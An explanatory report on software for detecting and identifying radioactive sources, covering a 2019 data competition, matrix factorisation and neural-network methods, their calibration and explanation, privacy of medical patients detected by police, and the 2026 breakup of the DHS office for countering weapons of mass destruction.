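Researchers had long found it hard to compare identification programs for city searches because each group tested its program on its own data. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, sponsored a competition that gave everyone the same data. Government laboratories competed in the 2018 Urban Radiological Search Competition. A public round, called Detecting Radiological Threats in Urban Areas, ran from 8 March to 19 April 2019 on Topcoder, a website for programming contests, with $100,000 in prizes.

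Oak Ridge National Laboratory simulated all the data by modelling a sodium iodide detector travelling along several blocks of a street. Each trip, or run, produced a list of gamma rays with the time and energy of each. The model left out parked cars, pedestrians, other traffic and the search vehicle itself, so the detector moved alone a metre above the ground. Because the data were simulated, the organisers knew exactly which runs contained a source, what it was and where it was, which is extremely difficult with real measurements.

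Contestants received almost 10,000 runs with answers and about 16,000 without. For each run without answers, they had to decide whether it contained a source, which of six types the source was, and when the detector passed closest to it. The types included nuclear, medical and industrial material. The organisers ranked the final entries on a hidden part of the data, which contained more of the difficult cases than the practice runs did.

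The organisers awarded 6 points for correctly reporting that a run had no source. They deducted 2 points for a false alarm, for missing a source, or for reporting one in the wrong place. A source reported in the right place earned up to 2 points, one for naming it correctly and one for how precisely it was located.

These prices determine how sure a contestant should be before reporting a source. Let q be the probability that a run contains a source, and assume that the program would name and place it perfectly. Reporting it pays if:

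2q − 2(1 − q) > −2q + 6(1 − q)

This is true when q is above two-thirds. *How to Host a Data Competition* (Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the 2018 round, runs without a source counted half as much as the others, and the same reasoning gives a threshold of one-third. The two rounds therefore rewarded quite different behaviour.

Topcoder justified the heavier penalty in its rules on the grounds that a working detector must not raise too many false alarms. The penalty also partly made up for the artificially high share of practice runs that contained a source, which was about half. Neither the penalty nor that share suits a real search. An officer who thought there was a one-in-a-hundred chance that a van held nuclear material would investigate it.

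The public round drew 71 participants and 1,614 submissions. The winning entry combined many neural networks, which examined each run over several lengths of time. They were trained on the practice runs and did not use stored source patterns. Salathe (2022), in *Machine Learning for Applied Nuclear Physics*, reported that the matrix factorisation method with which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had won in 2018 came 13th. That method analysed the data over one fixed length of time, and Salathe attributed the result to rivals that also used information about how the signal changed over time.

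The change in scoring may have contributed. In 2018 Berkeley's entry detected about 75 per cent of sources and correctly cleared 93 per cent of runs without one. The runner-up, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, was generally better at clearing runs without a source and finished only 1.3 points behind, according to Berkeley Lab. Under the 2019 scoring, the order might have been different.

*Detecting, identifying, and localizing radiological material in urban environments using scan statistics* (Porter and Akakpo, 2020) describes one of the best 2019 entries, a program that scored each gamma ray by how much more likely its energy was to come from a given source than from the background. The program added up the scores over a few seconds for every source type at every moment in the run, and reported a source if the highest total passed a threshold. At one arbitrarily chosen threshold, it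 raised 23 false alarms in 4,000 runs without a source and missed 388 of 4,800 sources, or about 8 per cent. It correctly named 93 per cent of the sources it detected. A slightly higher threshold would have removed every false alarm but caused more misses.

If the runs averaged two minutes, 23 false alarms in 4,000 runs is about one for every six hours of driving. A search team would find that tolerable, but the simulated street had no traffic and few of the unexpected events of a real one. Porter and Akakpo also tested the program on the easier practice runs, so their results are not comparable with Berkeley's in 2018.

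A single ranking hides differences of this kind. In *Getting More Out of Data Competition Results with Pareto Fronts*, Anderson-Cook, Lu and Burke (2019) counted 19 measures behind each score: detection, naming and location for each of the six source types, plus the share of empty runs cleared. They then looked for entries that no other entry beat, where beating an entry meant doing at least as well on every measure considered and better on at least one. Of 1,479 valid submissions, between 110 and 294 met this test, depending on which measures they considered. A city's choice among these should depend on what it is looking for. The National Research Council's committee had made a similar objection to the single score for the spectroscopic portals.

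Moore and colleagues, using data from the first round, found that different methods fail on different runs. Their neural network got 185 of 1,800 test runs wrong and a simpler method got 237 wrong, but both were wrong on only 120. This helps explain why the winner of the public round combined many models.

The scoring also differed from police work in giving a program as much credit for finding a medical isotope as for finding weapon material. Two of the six types were medical isotopes. On a real street, detecting one would usually be a nuisance alarm caused by a patient. The correct name could help an officer end the stop sooner, but the detection itself would not be useful.

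### Software that relearns the background

Berkeley's researchers continued to work on matrix factorisation. In *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Jones, Bandstra and colleagues (2025) tried to account for a background that changes as the detector moves.

Non-negative matrix factorisation describes many spectra as mixtures of a few basic patterns. Suppose that X is a table with one background spectrum in each row and one energy range in each column. The method approximates it as the product of two smaller tables:

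X ≈ A × V

Each row of V is a basic pattern, and each row of A gives the amount of each pattern in one measurement. "Non-negative" means that neither table contains numbers below zero, which makes sense because a street cannot emit a negative number of gamma rays. About three patterns are usually enough to describe the background that a moving detector records.

To look for a source, the software first fits a new spectrum using the background patterns alone. It then adds the stored pattern of one isotope and fits the spectrum again. If L measures how badly a fit matches the data, the evidence for that isotope is:

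evidence = 2 × (L without the isotope − L with it)

The software repeats this for each isotope in its library. It raises an alarm if the largest result is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and it reports the isotope that produced that result.

In the conventional version, developers work out the background patterns once, from data collected beforehand. If the vehicle then enters an area unlike any in those data, ordinary streets can look suspicious. The adaptive version keeps recent measurements that raised no alarm and regularly recalculates the patterns from them.

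Jones and colleagues compared the adaptive version with four other methods on simulated drives from a public dataset called RADAI (Radiological Anomaly Detection and Identification), which contains 21 sources. One method used only the total count, two compared parts of the spectrum, and the fourth was conventional factorisation. At a false alarm rate of about one in eight hours, the adaptive version detected more sources than any of the others. That rate is strict for software that checks a new spectrum every second, since it allows one false alarm in 28,800 checks. The comparison covered only detection, because some of the methods cannot name isotopes. Commercial products were not included because their makers keep the methods secret.

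The ranking over all 21 sources therefore comes from simulation. The researchers also tested three of the methods on real drives, with four sources and eight passes in each arrangement. The adaptive version generally did best, except on naturally occurring material, which the researchers had deliberately made it less likely to flag. With only eight passes, even eight successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 69 per cent, by the same reasoning applied earlier to the Nevada tests.

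The researchers used real measurements to compare false alarms. They trained both versions of factorisation on data from a large city and tested them on data from a distant rural area. The conventional version raised many false alarms, and so did the adaptive one until it had recalculated its background. The adaptive version also raised far fewer during a rainstorm, when a conventional version trained on data without rain could keep raising them for hours. For a search team that travels between cities, fewer false alarms may matter more than a small gain in detection.

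### Treating radiation as a picture

In *Computer vision-based neural networks for radioisotope identification in urban environments*, Bachleda, Minar and colleagues (2026) used the same simulated dataset but turned its spectra into images. They stacked the spectra from successive moments, with energy running across and time down, so a passing source appears as a brief mark at the energies of its gamma rays. They then gave them to three kinds of neural network designed for, or adapted to, images.

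The dataset has 300 simulated drives for training and 300 for testing, each about an hour long. The streets are more varied than in the 2019 competition, and the simulated weather includes rain. In a typical set-up, about 98.5 per cent of the pictures contained only background, so a network that labelled every picture "background" would nearly always be right but would never detect a source. The researchers therefore used a training method that gives more weight to cases that are hard to classify.

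A convolutional network, which scans its input for local patterns, performed best of the three. The table compares it with conventional matrix factorisation at three limits on false alarms.

| Limit on false alarms | Method | Sources detected | Sources detected and correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under one an hour | Convolutional network | 43.3% | 29.5% |
| Under one an hour | Matrix factorisation | 41.5% | 26.3% |
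| Under one in four hours | Convolutional network | 21.0% | 17.4% |
| Under one in four hours | Matrix factorisation | 33.5% | 22.3% |
| Under one in eight hours | Convolutional network | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| Under one in eight hours | Matrix factorisation | 29.8% | 20.3% |

The network did slightly better than the older method at the loosest false-alarm limit and much worse at the stricter ones. A crew on an eight-hour shift might accept one false alarm but would tire of eight, so the older method looks better for that work. The percentages are low partly because the dataset's designers chose sources that are hard to detect. These figures do not predict how often police would find a real source.

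When the network did detect a source, it was more likely than factorisation to identify it correctly. At the strictest limit, it correctly identified about 86 per cent of the sources it detected, against 68 per cent for factorisation. Factorisation was better on industrial isotopes, and the network was better on nuclear material. Bachleda and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

The networks were tested only in simulation and compared with conventional factorisation instead of the adaptive version, so it is unclear from the two papers which new method is better. The results also may not carry over to a real street. According to *Validation of simulated training sets using a convolutional neural network* (2025), most work on identifying isotopes in cities has relied on laboratory or simulated data, and accuracy is likely to fall significantly when a model is used in a new environment.

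### What an alarm reveals about a passer-by

A police officer with a detector that identifies isotopes can learn something about a stranger's health. Technetium-99m usually means the person had a medical scan within the past day or so. Iodine-131 suggests thyroid disease, and fluorine-18 usually means a PET scan, often for cancer. Travellers expect officials to inspect them at a border, but commuters do not expect the police to learn about their health.

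In the roadside survey, technetium-99m made up about 60 per cent of the anomalies that analysts labelled in the first month. If that share held, the 19 detectors registered it nearly 30,000 times in all. Many of these detections probably came from patients, though some came from deliveries to hospitals, and some people must have passed more than once.

Patients who have had iodine treatment are especially likely to set off detectors. Iodine-131 accounted for only 0.34 per cent of medical procedures in the American statistics that Hoteling and colleagues used, but for 9.2 per cent of the medical anomalies, 27 times its share of procedures. They attributed this to the isotope's long stay in the body. Unlike detections of the other medical isotopes, those of iodine-131 also peaked during the morning commute, which suggests that some patients had already resumed their daily routines. The same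 person could set off the same detector several mornings in a row.

Police are generally trained to follow a sequence like the one used at borders, except that they question the person instead of checking a cargo's papers. They ask, among other things, whether the person has recently had medical treatment, and can then use a handheld identifier to check whether the isotope fits the answer. Patients who have left their hospital document at home can offer only their word, and may have to explain their diagnosis on a crowded pavement.

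The choice of instrument affects how much a patient has to disclose. A simple worn detector shows only that radiation is higher than usual, so the officer has to ask the patient why. An identifier can shorten the stop by confirming the patient's explanation, but it also displays the isotope, which strongly suggests the illness. A screen that showed only "medical" would reveal less, but the officer could not check whether the isotope matched the treatment, and the instrument might still store the full spectrum.

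The survey's database held spectra and times, and the researchers made the data available to others for developing software. A spectrum does not contain a name, but a time and a place can identify someone if another record, such as camera footage, covers the same moment.

Salathe described work at Berkeley Lab in which software finds vehicles and other objects in camera or laser-scanner data, tracks them, and works out which track best matches the radiation signal. An officer who knows which car caused the alarm does not have to stop the cars around it. However, the software also links an otherwise anonymous radiation reading, and the medical condition that probably explains it, to an image.

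Cities have published little about how long they keep such records or who may see them. Deleting everything once an officer clears an alarm would protect patients best, but it would also destroy the evidence needed to check whether the officer or the software was right. The spectroscopic portal programme lacked that evidence because nobody kept the measurements together with the cargo records. The city equivalent of a cargo record is an account of who the person was and why they were radioactive. A city could keep the spectrum and the outcome but delete the image and the name. Specialists could then still look for patterns in the errors, but they could not go back to the person to check whether a particular alarm had been wrongly cleared.

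## Neural networks that identify isotopes, from laboratory to field, 2017 to 2026

Bachleda and colleagues trained and tested their networks for city searches on simulated drives. Most research on neural networks for isotope identification also depends on simulation, because measured spectra with reliable labels are scarce. Much recent work has tried to measure and narrow the gap between results in simulation and on real detectors.

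### How a network learns to name an isotope

A neural network is a calculation done in layers, with many adjustable numbers called weights. For isotope identification, the input is a spectrum, often a list of about a thousand counts, one for each energy range. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, combines them and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each isotope on a fixed list.

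A standard formula turns the scores into percentages. If s_i is the score for isotope i, and the list has n isotopes, the share for that isotope is:

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

The shares always add up to 100 per cent. An instrument can display the isotope with the largest share as its answer and that share as its confidence.

The weights start out random, so the first answers are useless. During training, the software analyses spectra whose isotopes are known and calculates a penalty for each answer, usually the negative logarithm of the share it gave to the correct isotope. If it gives caesium-137 a 20 per cent share for a caesium-137 spectrum, the penalty is 1.6; at 90 per cent it is 0.1. The software then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over many thousands or millions of spectra.

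Library matching, by contrast, starts from patterns that people supply. Users can add an isotope by adding its pattern, whereas a network must be retrained. Fitting library patterns also leaves an unexplained remainder, and a large one is a warning that something is missing from the library. The network described here gives no such warning. It can, however, learn from examples how an isotope's spectrum varies between measurements, without a formula for that variation. It will also learn accidental regularities in the examples.

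Olmos and colleagues first applied neural networks to isotope identification in 1991, according to Lalor, Adams and Hagen (2024) in *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification*. Kamuda and two colleagues published a neural-network identification algorithm in 2017. In 2019 Liang's group trained a convolutional network on simulated mixtures and achieved high accuracy on low-resolution spectra. In 2020 Daniel and colleagues reported more than 90 per cent accuracy on real data with a network trained only on simulated spectra, while another group had mixed results when it combined simulated and measured data.

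### Why researchers train on simulated spectra

Recording labelled spectra requires repeatedly placing known sources in front of a detector. This is slow and expensive for any isotope, and few laboratories are allowed to hold nuclear material. Lalor and colleagues point out that the labels are also incomplete because they leave out the background in each spectrum.

Simulation avoids these problems. A program calculates the pattern that an isotope should produce in a given detector, then adds background and random scatter. Lalor and colleagues simulated about 1.4 million spectra for each of two detectors, in less than 15 minutes per detector on a laptop. Mirion Technologies, which makes radiation detectors, trained a network on millions of simulated spectra covering ten detector models and checked it on measured spectra that experts had analysed, according to a company poster by Persson and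 Cianci, *General Purpose Radionuclide Identifier for HPGe Spectra using Siamese Neural Networks*.

Simulated spectra never exactly match measured ones, because detector models are imperfect, real backgrounds are unpredictable, and real sources contain traces of other isotopes. Lalor and colleagues tested a network trained only on simulated spectra, and it correctly identified about 75 per cent of measurements from a handheld detector.

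The gap can be smaller if part of the training data is real. *Validation of simulated training sets using a convolutional neural network* describes a network trained on simulated spectra of five isotopes combined with real background from detectors in a large city. Its lowest accuracy for any isotope was 96 per cent on simulated spectra and 89.8 per cent on real ones from the same detectors. The researchers labelled the real spectra by sorting them into similar groups and inspecting samples by eye, so some labels may be wrong. The test was also fairly easy, because they took the real spectra from the tenth with the highest counts and discarded groups that contained several isotopes.

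Training on measured spectra does not guarantee good results in a new setting either. In *AI-Enhanced Radiation Classification in ROS*, Lee, Contreras and colleagues (2026) trained a program on laboratory measurements of seven isotopes. Instead of a neural network, they used boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. The program was 95 per cent accurate on laboratory spectra set aside for testing. They then mounted the detector on a wheeled robot, and the program named the source correctly in 30 of 42 trials, or 71 per cent.

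The program identified five isotopes correctly in all six trials of each and misidentified the other two, barium-133 and europium-152, in all six. An officer can often correct random errors by measuring again and taking the most frequent answer, but here a second measurement would probably have produced the same wrong name.

### Adapting a network without labelled field data

One remedy is to train the network further on a few labelled spectra from the real detector. In the 2024 work, 64 such spectra raised accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent. A network trained on those 64 alone reached 80 per cent, so the earlier training on simulated spectra also helped.

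Somebody still has to label the 64 spectra, and more for each new type of detector. Border posts record plenty of spectra without confirmed labels. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026) tested whether such spectra could help. They first trained networks on labelled simulated spectra, then continued the training with real spectra whose labels they had hidden. They wanted the networks to represent real and simulated spectra in the same way internally, so that what the networks had learned from the simulated spectra would apply to the real ones.

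One of their methods minimises this total:

penalty = naming error on simulated spectra + λ × difference between the two sets of features

The features are the numbers that the network produces just before its final scores, and λ sets how much weight the difference between simulated and real features gets. One method measures this difference directly, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Another trains a second network to tell simulated features from real ones, and penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds. The researchers tried seven methods on five network designs, and trained each combination ten times from different random starting points.

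The real data were 15,091 spectra from a handheld lanthanum bromide detector and 10,440 from a sodium iodide one, covering 32 isotopes, which staff at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) recorded in 2018. The table gives the average accuracy on spectra set aside for testing, for a transformer (the type of network used in chatbots) with the method based on maximum mean discrepancy.

| Real detector | Simulated spectra only | After adaptation without labels | Trained on labelled real spectra |
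|---|---|---|---|
| Lanthanum bromide | 75.4% | 90.4% | 100% |
| Sodium iodide | 74.9% | 90.5% | 100% |

Adaptation removed about three fifths of the errors, and other network designs improved by similar amounts. But the test was easy, as the last column shows. Each real spectrum contained one isotope with a strong signal, and the 2024 work had found that about 500 labelled examples were enough for perfect scores. The training and test spectra also came from the same set of measurements, so they were more alike than spectra from trucks screened in different years will be. The manufacturers in the Nevada portal tests had a similar advantage when they practised on the test materials.

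Lalor and colleagues also ran a harder test, using the output of a second simulation program in place of real data. The spectra contained up to 14 of 55 isotopes, and the networks estimated how much each isotope contributed. A perfect score was 1. The best method raised one network design's score from 0.653 to 0.691, while training the same design on labelled data gave 0.895. Some methods lowered the score, and one cut another design's score from 0.623 to 0.390.

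The researchers could tell which methods helped because they had labels for the validation and test spectra. A border service with only unlabelled spectra could not easily tell whether adaptation had improved or damaged its network, so it would still need some labelled measurements for checking.

The mix of isotopes may also be a problem. Every isotope was equally common in the simulated data, whereas nearly all sources at a border are natural or medical. Making the two datasets look alike overall could therefore push some ordinary spectra towards rare isotopes. Lalor and colleagues leave isotopes missing from the field data for future work. They could not release the real spectra, which are sensitive, so outsiders cannot repeat that part of the study.

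### Networks against statistical fitting

The method that networks would replace is quite good. Phan, Bobin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification*, compared convolutional networks with a program that fits each spectrum as a mixture of known patterns. The program is close to the whole-spectrum library fitting described earlier, with a statistical test to decide how many isotopes to include. They simulated 200,000 spectra for each of three scenarios. Each spectrum contained natural background and up to four of nine isotopes, or eight in one scenario. To make the comparison fair, they set both methods to report an absent isotope in about 1 per cent of spectra.

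The strictest measure was the share of spectra for which a method named every isotope present and no others. The table gives this share for the better of the two networks and for the fitting program. In some rows the energy scale drifts because temperature changes a crystal's light output, which shifts the whole spectrum along the energy axis.

| Condition | Network | Statistical fitting |
|---|---|---|
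| Patterns known exactly | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Scale drifts by up to 2 per cent, and neither method allows for it | 85.5% | 67.4% |
| Scale drifts by up to 10 per cent, and both methods allow for it | 93.8% | 96.6% |

Fitting was better when its patterns were correct or it could adjust them, and the network was better when the patterns were wrong and could not be adjusted. A scenario with a different distortion gave the same ranking. Fitting does worse with wrong patterns because it has to account for the whole spectrum with the patterns it has. If the caesium pattern is slightly off, it makes up the difference by adding isotopes that are not present. A convolutional network detects local shapes such as peaks, which a small shift affects less.

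The usual accuracy figure hides most of this. Under the uncorrected drift, the fitting program's accuracy, averaged over the nine isotopes, was still 95.15 per cent. But a spectrum is only completely right if all nine decisions are right. If errors were independent, the share of spectra with at least one error would be:

1 − 0.9515⁹ ≈ 0.36

The actual share was about 33 per cent, so an officer using a program that is 95 per cent accurate would get a wrong or incomplete list for about one spectrum in three.

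Both methods benefited from how the researchers made the data. The networks trained on spectra from the same simulation that produced the test, and in the distorted scenarios the fitting program used a minimum contribution that the researchers had built into the data. Both methods also relied on a known background, an assumption that suits a fixed portal better than a car moving through a city.

A comparison on measured spectra favoured machine learning. Emmons, Truax and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP*, used about 1,600 germanium spectra from nuclear forensics work at PNNL and a list of 65 isotopes. Their best model, which again used boosted trees, scored 0.97, against 0.84 for a widely used commercial program with the same list. The score is called F1:

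F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of reported isotopes that are really there, and recall is the share of isotopes really there that the program reports.

On 123 newer spectra the F1 scores fell to 0.92 for the trees and 0.80 for the commercial program. The trees had a precision and a recall of 0.92 each, so they missed 8 per cent of the isotopes present. The commercial program had a recall of 0.97 and missed only 3 per cent, but its precision was 0.68, so about a third of the isotopes it reported were absent. F1 counts missed and wrongly reported isotopes equally, which is reasonable for an analyst who wants a short, clean list to start from, but at a border a missed isotope can matter far more than an extra one.

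The result also depended on analysts, who had fitted the peaks in every spectrum before the model received it. Lonsway, Truax and colleagues (2026), at the same laboratory, instead used software to compress the spectra and identified isotopes from the compressed versions. Their average F1 score for 65 isotopes was 0.85, though this may not be strictly comparable with the earlier figure. A handheld identifier at a border post has a less precise detector than either study used, and no analyst.

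### Explaining an answer

A weight in a network has no obvious meaning, so users cannot read the reason for an answer from the weights. Researchers have therefore borrowed methods that show which parts of the input affected it. The most common in this field is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. It starts from the model's average output and shares out the difference between that and the output for one particular spectrum:

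output for this spectrum = average output + sum of the credits for all parts of the spectrum

Suppose that a model gives caesium-137 a share of 3 per cent on average, but 95 per cent for one truck of blueberries. SHAP divides the 92-point difference among the energy ranges. If the model relies on caesium-137's main gamma-ray line, most of those points go to the range around 662 keV.

To find how much credit each part of the spectrum gets, the software blanks out parts in many combinations and records how the output changes. With 64 parts there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, about 18 billion billion, so it tries a random sample. In *Explaining machine-learning models for gamma-ray detection and identification*, Bandstra, Curtis and colleagues (2023) showed that filling the blanked parts with the average of the whole spectrum, as one might do with a photograph, creates features that no real spectrum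 has. They got the steadiest results by filling them with the usual shape of the background.

Bandstra and colleagues also compared SHAP with three other methods on a network trained for city searches. All four highlighted the right energies for caesium-137. For thallium-201, an isotope used in heart scans, the two methods that rely on the network's internal gradients gave wrong results, while SHAP and a closely related method agreed with each other. They recommended SHAP because it needs the least tuning.

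Explanations of this kind can expose faults that are hard to see from accuracy alone. The lanthanum bromide crystal in the 2026 adaptation study gives off a weak X-ray signal of its own at 32 keV. SHAP showed that the network trained only on simulated spectra relied on this signal in a potassium-40 measurement, confusing it with X-rays from europium-152. That network identified only 17 per cent of the potassium-40 spectra correctly. After adaptation, the network relied on the potassium line at about 1,460 keV, and its accuracy for potassium rose to 83 per cent. An instrument with the original fault would make routine nuisance alarms from potassium fertiliser harder to resolve.

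Emmons and colleagues applied SHAP to individual peaks and found that their models relied on both the right peaks and context. Niobium-97 decays within hours and usually appears only because its longer-lived parent, zirconium-97, is producing it. The models used the zirconium peak as well as the niobium one to identify niobium-97, as an experienced analyst might. In another case, the presence of isotopes that often accompany yttrium-93 led the models to report it incorrectly in a sample where analysts had not detected it. Associations learned in a forensics laboratory could be unreliable for identifying isotopes in a truck.

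SHAP can also contrast two possible answers. In one simulated spectrum, Bandstra and colleagues' network gave 88.5 per cent to iodine-131, the correct answer, and 9 per cent to barium-133. The strongest lines of the two isotopes, at 364 and 356 keV, are too close for a sodium iodide detector to separate. The contrast showed that a weaker iodine line at 637 keV, which barium lacks, had helped the network favour iodine.

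Such a chart is useful to a specialist, who knows where the lines should be and can tell that a potassium answer based on 32 keV is suspect. A customs officer would need the same knowledge to interpret it. Bandstra and colleagues expect explanations to help users in the field trust results and resolve alarms more efficiently, but they tested the methods on spectra, not on users. A plausible chart could also make an officer more confident in a wrong answer, because SHAP shows what moved the output, not whether the output is correct.

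An explanation for officers would have to refer to things they can check themselves, such as the declared goods. The charts are more likely to help specialists in expert support, who could receive them with the spectrum. Testing whether any explanation helps officers would take a trial in which some of the software's answers were deliberately wrong, comparing how many of these errors officers caught with and without an explanation.

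### Isotopes the network has never met

Because the shares add up to 100 per cent, a network of the kind described earlier has to assign them all to isotopes on its list, even when the true isotope is not on it. This happened in the roadside study in Virginia, where the models always misidentified an isotope that was missing from their training data.

Open set recognition is the ability to name known classes and reject unknown ones. One common approach, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), is to reject an answer if its probability is low, assuming that unfamiliar inputs produce low probabilities. That assumption often fails, and the range of possible unknowns is too large for any training set to represent.

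Two of the identification papers describe ways to detect unfamiliar spectra. *Multilabel proportion prediction and out-of-distribution detection on gamma spectra*, by Van Omen, Morrow and colleagues, presents a method that estimates the proportions of isotopes in a spectrum and flags spectra unlike those in its training data. *GAMMA_FLOW* (2025) describes a program that uses matrix factorisation instead of a neural network. Its example model covers four isotopes and the background, and the paper reports how many of the unknown spectra the model finds and how many of the spectra it flags are unknown. A stricter setting finds more unknowns but also flags more familiar spectra, which a specialist must then examine.

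The other studies mostly tested isotopes that their programs had been trained to identify. Lee and colleagues state that they did not test isotopes outside their set of seven. Their software can at least report that nothing matches, because it scores each isotope separately and requires a score above 60 per cent for a match.

### Whether the confidence is honest

A confidence of 90 per cent is honest if answers with that confidence are right nine times out of ten. To check this, researchers sort the answers into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with the share of its answers that were correct:

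calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |share correct − average confidence|

Both studies by Lalor's group ran this test. In the 2026 study, the transformer trained only on simulated spectra had a calibration error of about 22 percentage points on each real detector. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was about 97 per cent and its accuracy 75 per cent. Adaptation cut the error to 4 points for lanthanum bromide and 6 for sodium iodide. The better calibration may matter more to an officer than the gain in accuracy, because a low confidence figure is one of the few signals that would prompt a call to a specialist.

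Phan and colleagues checked whether the 1 per cent rate of falsely named isotopes held in all conditions. The networks' rate was 1 per cent on average but drifted as the number of counts or isotopes changed. The fitting program kept to the 1 per cent rate when the patterns were known exactly.

In one case, Bandstra and colleagues' network made an overconfident error, giving 84.3 per cent to thallium-201 and 15.6 per cent to xenon-133, the true source. Both are medical isotopes, so an instrument that displayed only the category would have been right. But one that displayed thallium would have seemed to contradict a patient who said they had just had a lung scan with xenon.

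### When harmless sources vastly outnumber threats

Even an honest confidence figure is honest only for the mix of isotopes used to check it. If the mix changes, the odds between two isotopes change in proportion:

odds in traffic = odds from the network × (ratio in traffic / ratio in training)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network trained on equal numbers of examples of each isotope assigns a spectrum a 90 per cent probability of coming from a nuclear isotope and 10 per cent of coming from natural material, or odds of 9 to 1. If natural loads outnumber loads of that isotope by 100,000 to 1 in real traffic, the odds fall to 9 to 100,000. The probability that the truck carries the isotope is then about 0.009 per cent, not the 90 per cent shown on the screen. Correcting the estimate would require knowing how common the isotope is in real traffic, which nobody knows.

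Most of the studies used mixes of spectra very unlike those from real traffic. The simulated training sets in both of Lalor's studies contained equal numbers of each isotope. In Phan and colleagues' data, each isotope appeared in about a fifth of the spectra, so, as they point out, a program that never named any isotope would have been 80 per cent accurate. Lee and colleagues did not test measurements that contained only background.

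Bachleda and colleagues' simulated drives consisted almost entirely of background radiation, and their network performed worse than the older method when they allowed only a few false alarms. The developers of ERNIE, the machine-learning aid for portals, have published no comparable figures.

The rarer an isotope is, the larger the share of its apparent detections that will be mislabelled common isotopes. The study with real city background gives 89.8 per cent as the accuracy for barium-133, yet one of its tables shows that the network identified all 219 barium spectra correctly. These figures can both be true if 89.8 per cent is the share of the network's barium answers that were right, which would mean about 25 of 244 were wrong. The test set contained 12,230 spectra of two common medical isotopes, and mislabelling only 0.2 per cent of those as barium would be enough to produce the 25 errors.

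## Rules and responsibility for algorithmic identification, 2020 to 2026

Researchers can measure how often a program misidentifies isotopes, but someone in government has to decide what error rate is acceptable, approve the program and answer for its mistakes. In the United States, much of that responsibility changed hands in the spring of 2026, when Congress broke up the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD). The office had bought radiation detectors for other parts of the Department of Homeland Security and run the Securing the Cities programme for local police.

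### How Congress divided the office

The department formed CWMD in 2018 from two older offices. It had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023) reported that the office's legal authority was due to expire on 21 December 2023. Stopgap budgets extended it to 22 March 2024, and after that the office stayed open only because Congress kept funding it.

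The funding ended with U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–86* (2026), which became law on 30 April. The breakdown by agency is in the Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*. Section 4 of the law gives that statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as the joint statement that normally accompanies a bill agreed by both chambers. It cancels the statement's sections on immigration enforcement and the Border Patrol but leaves the transfers of CWMD's work in place.

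| Recipient | What it took over | Funding for fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and Border Protection | Buying portals, handheld identifiers and other detectors | $37.7 million |
| Customs and Border Protection | Support for the portals | $4.4 million |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) | Securing the Cities | $34.5 million |
| FEMA | Training, biological programmes and operational support | $182.2 million |
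| Science and Technology Directorate | Research and development of detectors, and forensics | $54.4 million |
| Office of the Secretary | Risk assessment, planning of detection and monitoring of disease | $57.2 million |
| Transportation Security Administration, Coast Guard and Secret Service | Their own portable detectors and identifiers | $4.6 million |

The total is about $375 million, of which customs received 11 per cent and FEMA 58 per cent. The customs purchasing money includes $20.5 million for the existing portal programme and $13.9 million for replacing portals, so the replacement effort continued after the office that had struggled with it no longer existed.

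Customs now buys the portals that its own officers use. When other offices set the requirements, first the detection office and then CWMD, customs thought both sets would produce too many needless alarms. The change gives customs, whose officers spend hours on those alarms, more control over how many there are. The department's policy office now judges which threats are likely, so it and customs could still disagree about which improbable threats a portal must detect.

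Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security to appoint a senior civil servant in the policy office to coordinate this work across the department. The Secretary also had 90 days, until 29 July 2026, to brief the appropriations committees on how the department would prevent any decline in the work CWMD used to do. It is not clear from public reports whether the department has appointed the coordinator.

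The arrangement may change again. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027, released 27 days before the law passed, would put CWMD's risk, planning and research work in a new office within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Congressional Research Service, *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, 2026). Like Congress, the administration would give the large detection systems to customs.

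### The arguments over dispersal

The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) gave a legal reason for moving the critical functions of the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) to other agencies. Most programmes whose authorisation lapses can continue if Congress funds them, but the law on CWMD terminated the office itself on the expiry date. The committee therefore declined to keep funding "a terminated office". This is a good reason for Congress to make an explicit choice, but it is not evidence that several agencies would do the work better than one, and Congress could also have renewed the office's authority.

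In *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, Coyle (2026) argued that portals fitted the customs mission and that training fitted FEMA, which already ran much of the department's training. He also expected the office's work to lose influence inside the department, because a coordinator would replace an assistant secretary. He wanted Congress to rewrite the underlying law and at least hold oversight hearings.

In April 2025, Mary Ellen Callahan, who headed CWMD from 2023 to 2025, argued against closing it in The Hill's *The US can't afford to dismantle DHS's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*. She wrote that the office cost less than 1 per cent of the department's budget and that no state could prepare alone for a rare disaster. She said much of its value came from relationships. She had watched it coordinate trained teams from as far away as Massachusetts and Florida at the Indianapolis 500 motor race,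 and she said its biological monitoring programme provided the only regular meeting between public health and public safety leaders in Seattle. She warned that cities hosting the 2026 football World Cup would struggle to find equipment and experts without the office.

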